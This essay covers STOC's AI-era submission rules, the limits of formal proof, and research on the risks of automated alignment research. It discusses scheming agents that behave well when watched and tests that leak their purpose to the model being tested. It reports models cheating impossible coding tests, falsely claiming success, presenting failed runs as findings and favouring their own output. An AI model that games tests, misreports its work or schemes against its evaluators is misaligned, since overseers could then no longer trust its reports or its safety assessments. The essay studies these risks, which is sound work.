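The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules in response to AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. The organisers expected too many submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. The previous two conferences received about 800 papers each. The public list for 2027 has 1,665, even though no author may appear on more than five.

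The new rules also make authors' names and papers public during review. Authors and reviewers may use language models, but reviewers must evaluate the work themselves. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, every listed author must be human and is responsible for the submission.

The most unusual requirement is a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to appear on screen and allow an AI system to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. If the videos average 25 minutes, watching them all would take about 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

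The video rule makes sense because a conference is also a place to learn, and because the rule gives the community a person who can answer for the work. It would serve the second purpose better if reviewers could ask questions, since an author can rehearse a script without understanding it. The video doesn't test whether the theorem is true. An author could give an excellent talk about a proof with a sign error, and nobody could have explained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in half an hour on the day it appeared.

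In June 2026 a group of mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, which warned that AI companies were threatening the integrity of proof and attribution. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large-scale effort to formalise mathematics but fear that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. One reason to be careful is that a mistake in a definition affects every later theorem that uses the definition.

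### Questions without a formal statement

Proof checkers work well in mathematics because mathematicians have spent centuries making their definitions precise. Even so, Buzzard found that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Most questions that overseers face have no precise definition to translate into code.

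Suppose Ruth's company uses an AI assistant to answer email, and she wants a proof that it will never reveal confidential information. She could require that it never copy text from a file marked "confidential". A program could check that, but the assistant could still reveal the contents in its own words. She could instead require that its replies be the same whatever the confidential files contain. That would stop the leaks, but if her calendar is confidential, the assistant could no longer decline a meeting because she is busy.

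Ruth wants something between these two rules, and it depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they might do with the answer. She can recognise many bad replies, but she cannot write a definition that covers them all, and her colleagues might disagree with her about some. A language model could propose a definition, but she would then have to judge whether it matched what she meant.

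A proof also cannot supply facts about the world. Whichever rule Ruth chooses, it will not protect a confidential file that somebody forgot to mark. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the premise "every confidential file is marked", but someone has to look at the files to find out whether the premise is true.

Parts of many jobs can be stated formally, and having people check those parts by hand would be wasteful. Ruth can use a proof checker to confirm that her invoices are in date order and that none are missing. But the proof will be just as valid if a supplier has sent an invoice for work that nobody did.

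## Human review of AI research on alignment

Nobody knows how to state formally that an AI system has no hidden aims, so no proof checker can confirm it. Researchers have to judge it from experiments, and AI agents are doing more and more of that research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI argue that developers who rely on research done by AI agents could release a dangerous system while sincerely believing it was safe. They accept that people and AI systems both make mistakes on such questions, but they expect the AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find.

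### From one generation of agents to the next

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise proceeds one generation at a time. Human researchers and the current AI agents study how to make the next generation safe, then produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimated probability is high enough, developers put the new agent to work, including on the assessment of its successor. People hand over more of the research to AI agents with each generation.

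The assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 agents assessed at a 1% risk should turn out to be scheming. Even a small chance of error matters because the plan has many stages. If each of 20 assessments had an independent 2% chance of passing a scheming agent, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 33%.

Bowkis and colleagues examine how the plan could fail when agents with no hidden aims produce research that looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside two other ways it could fail. One is that the first agents might already be scheming and sabotage the research. The other is that the research might find no solution, in which case developers would at least know they had failed.

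### Tasks without a clear test of success

A *crisp* task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples include proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy* task lacks such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without a definition that covers every bus. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* if people's judgements of the results are systematically wrong.

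Bowkis and colleagues think a safety assessment requires at least two tasks of this kind. Developers cannot put a powerful agent somewhere it could do serious harm and see what happens, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests. Somebody then has to judge how well a good result predicts the agent's behaviour elsewhere, and combine the results of many studies into one estimate.

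Experienced researchers have difficulty even with simpler judgements about alignment research. For a test called TASTE, Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion and the exclusion of answers that people were unsure of raised agreement to 68%. Agreement does not prove that a judgement is right, but if one proposal is better, two people who disagree about which one it is cannot both be right.

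Agents that learn from people's judgements will learn the errors in those judgements, so humans and AI systems share this limit. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI research may still be harder to check than human research.

### Mistakes that get past reviewers

Their main reason is optimisation pressure, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others.

Suppose a batch of studies contains 20 mistakes, ten obvious and ten subtle. Reviewers catch nine of the obvious ones and one of the subtle ones, or half of them. Training then removes nine obvious mistakes and one subtle one, leaving one obvious and nine subtle. At the same rates, reviewers now catch an average of 1.8 of the remaining ten, or 18%.

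Reviewers now miss about 8 mistakes, compared with 10 before, so the research is slightly better. The danger is that they now find about 2 mistakes instead of 10, and could easily conclude that the research is five times as reliable. The number of missed mistakes would rise only if training also taught the agents to make wrong results more convincing.

Bowkis and colleagues show that models make mistakes on hard tasks and sometimes misreport their work. When given impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But these are all cases that people discovered, so they cannot show how many mistakes go undiscovered. The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which approval rose while accuracy fell, is more relevant to undiscovered mistakes, but it did not involve human reviewers.

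Human researchers also try to please reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues claim that the pressure to do so is stronger in research done by AI. That is plausible for agents whose training includes a huge number of human ratings, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Mistakes that people would not make

AI agents may also make mistakes that human reviewers do not think of. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested may see the name and behave well because of it.

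The example is hypothetical, but models can pick up on subtler clues. Bowkis and colleagues cite *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024), which found that GPT-4 was significantly better than two weaker models at recognising its own writing. A model might therefore notice, from signs that no human reviewer would think to check, that another model wrote the test. The finding supports the claim that such leaks are possible, but not the claim that reviewers miss unfamiliar mistakes more often than familiar ones.

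Differences between people and models can also help reviewers. Shi and colleagues found that groups of people correctly answered many questions that a model got wrong. Unfamiliar mistakes are a problem mainly when nobody thinks to look for them. Once someone has noticed the file name, a simple program can check every future test for the same fault.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Agents copied from one model or trained on the same data may all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

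We can calculate how much difference this makes. Suppose Ruth, the reviewer in the earlier examples, starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each study gives the agent a test that a non-scheming agent always passes. Each study also relies on an assumption that has an 80% chance of being true. A scheming agent passes half the time if the assumption is true, and always passes if it is false.

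A scheming agent therefore passes any one test with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If ten studies rely on ten unrelated assumptions, it passes them all with a probability of 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. If they all rely on the same assumption, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5<sup>10</sup> + 0.2, or about 20%. The table gives the probability Ruth should assign to scheming after the agent has passed every test:

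| Number of studies | Unrelated assumptions | One shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 16.7% |

If Ruth overlooks the shared assumption, she will underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 30, even though she has judged each study correctly. Ninety more studies of the same kind would hardly help. Investigating the assumption would help far more. If she could be 98% sure of it instead of 80%, the risk after the original ten studies would be about 2%.

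Studies can be connected in ways that are harder to see than a shared theory. Suppose we toss two coins and record whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Groups of studies can depend on each other in the same way even if no pair does. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that relied on this being impossible would fail at once.

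Human researchers also share theories and methods, and reviewers share biases. The paper argues that AI agents add to these connections, but does not measure by how much. Shi and colleagues found that different companies' models make some of the same mistakes, which suggests that using several of them may help less than expected.

### More research than people can check

Agents can produce studies much faster than people can read them. More studies mean more mistakes in total and more possible connections between them. Reviewers may also feel pressure to work quickly, a point for which Bowkis and colleagues cite earlier work on people's reliance on automated systems. The flood of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 shows that the volume can be a problem, though mathematicians could pass some of the work to a proof checker.

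Reading a random sample of studies would save time and show how common recognisable mistakes are, but not how many mistakes reviewers fail to recognise. Reading only the most important studies would also save time, but if an agent picks them, reviewers have to trust its judgement about what matters.

The remaining reason is that people may be unable to follow some arguments. An agent might use concepts that people lack, or rules of thumb learned from enormous amounts of data. This is conjecture about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues give no example from alignment research. Developers could refuse to rely on any argument that people cannot evaluate, but they might then have to reject a method that works.

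### How science corrects its mistakes

Whole fields of science have been wrong about fuzzy questions. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists eventually found the mistake because they kept testing the field's ideas and building on them. This works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

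Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes in this way. If an assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a scheming agent before anyone finds the error, which could be catastrophic.

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but it may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading. Researchers who want to make AI more capable can often find a compromise, such as training a model to trade with pretend money and then with a small amount of real money. Griffin suggests that alignment research may have no similar compromise, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, learn from the catastrophe and then fix the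 model.

How serious this is depends partly on how much people can learn from weaker systems. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, people may be able to use the faults of one to anticipate those of the next. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. But a scheming agent has a reason to behave well wherever it expects people to catch misbehaviour, so good behaviour in a safe test is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

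A team of people working without AI would have the same difficulty. The lack of safe feedback makes undetected mistakes more dangerous whoever makes them, but it does not show that AI research contains more of them. A LessWrong reader discussing *Automated alignment is harder than you think* asked why the paper does not mention theories of science and whether it considers only a single agent. This is a reasonable question because rival groups correct many of the mistakes in science. Before acting on an assessment, developers could recover some of that benefit by asking outsiders to look for faults in it.

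### Tests of AI researchers in autumn 2026

The research group Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 tasks based on its own work. Each model received about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt at each task (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The two best models met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

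In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The mistake is easy to understand and fix, but someone who read only the conclusion would have learned something false.

In November, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task (Hong 2026: *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to make a model the only reviewer of research by its own copies.

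Epoch's staff caught these mistakes, and any they missed would not appear in the results, so the results do not show whether AI mistakes are especially hard to find.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower skill, how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. On eight AI research tasks, either a model or a human expert decided what to try, and the same coding agent always ran the experiments. A model that reached the expert's score in half the computing time had an efficiency of 2.

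Claude Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3 compared with the best human attempt at each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose results were easy to verify. When they hid the scoring method from two older Claude models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scores available, so the comparison does not show whether people would have done any better than the models if the scores had been hidden from them too.

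Models were also worse than experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The best human researchers began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a completely new component, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

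*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar contrast in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

These results fit the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Some alignment research is crisp, such as making models resist hostile prompts, one of the topics Jaffe and Sherburn covered. Agents may soon do much of that work better than people, while the people who depend on it get no better at judging what it shows.

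None of these experiments compares how often reviewers miss mistakes made by people and by AI. Researchers could make this comparison by collecting human and AI papers with naturally occurring mistakes that experts have since confirmed, then asking new reviewers to find the mistakes without knowing who wrote each paper. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise, in which one team has an agent hide errors in papers and another team, helped by agents, tries to find them.

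### Training on easier tasks

People's ratings are unreliable on tasks that are hard to supervise, so developers could train an agent on a task that is easier to supervise and hope that its skill will generalise. For example, developers may want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but have no reliable way to mark the designs. They could instead train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to mark.

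Models are already improving at a similar task. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The accuracy of the best models was about halfway between that of repeating the previous score and the highest that random variation would allow.

An agent that predicts a test's results perfectly may not know whether the test measures honesty. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that developers cannot check whether the skill has generalised to designing experiments unless they can judge the designs, which was the original difficulty. Models have learned to write well, but this is not reassuring because people can usually recognise good writing. Developers would need either a theory that predicts how skills generalise or a better way to judge experimental designs.

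### Splitting up the assessment

Scalable oversight might provide that better way. Methods such as debate could divide a safety assessment into smaller questions for people to answer. One question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new agent. Experts could still disagree about the answer, and a wrong one could invalidate the whole assessment. Dividing the assessment helps if each question is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is unclear how often this is true in alignment research.

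They are also concerned about how to combine the answers. Ruth could judge all ten studies correctly and still calculate a risk of 0.6% instead of 17%. In the debates where one side estimates probabilities, that side must consider every combination of answers, which allows for connections between the answers. But ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, and the debater would still have to recognise that the studies share an assumption.

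Bowkis and colleagues also consider training reviewers, giving them better tools and organising their discussions more carefully. They expect these measures to help but not to be enough. They suggest comparing methods on questions that experts can answer and other people cannot, and using the experts' answers to check whether a method works. A method that passes this test could still fail on questions too hard for the experts.

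Another proposal would give reviewers less to read so that they could examine each study more carefully. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain the same information. Developers would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. But if the original studies all relied on a false assumption, the new ones could score highly by leading to the same false conclusions.
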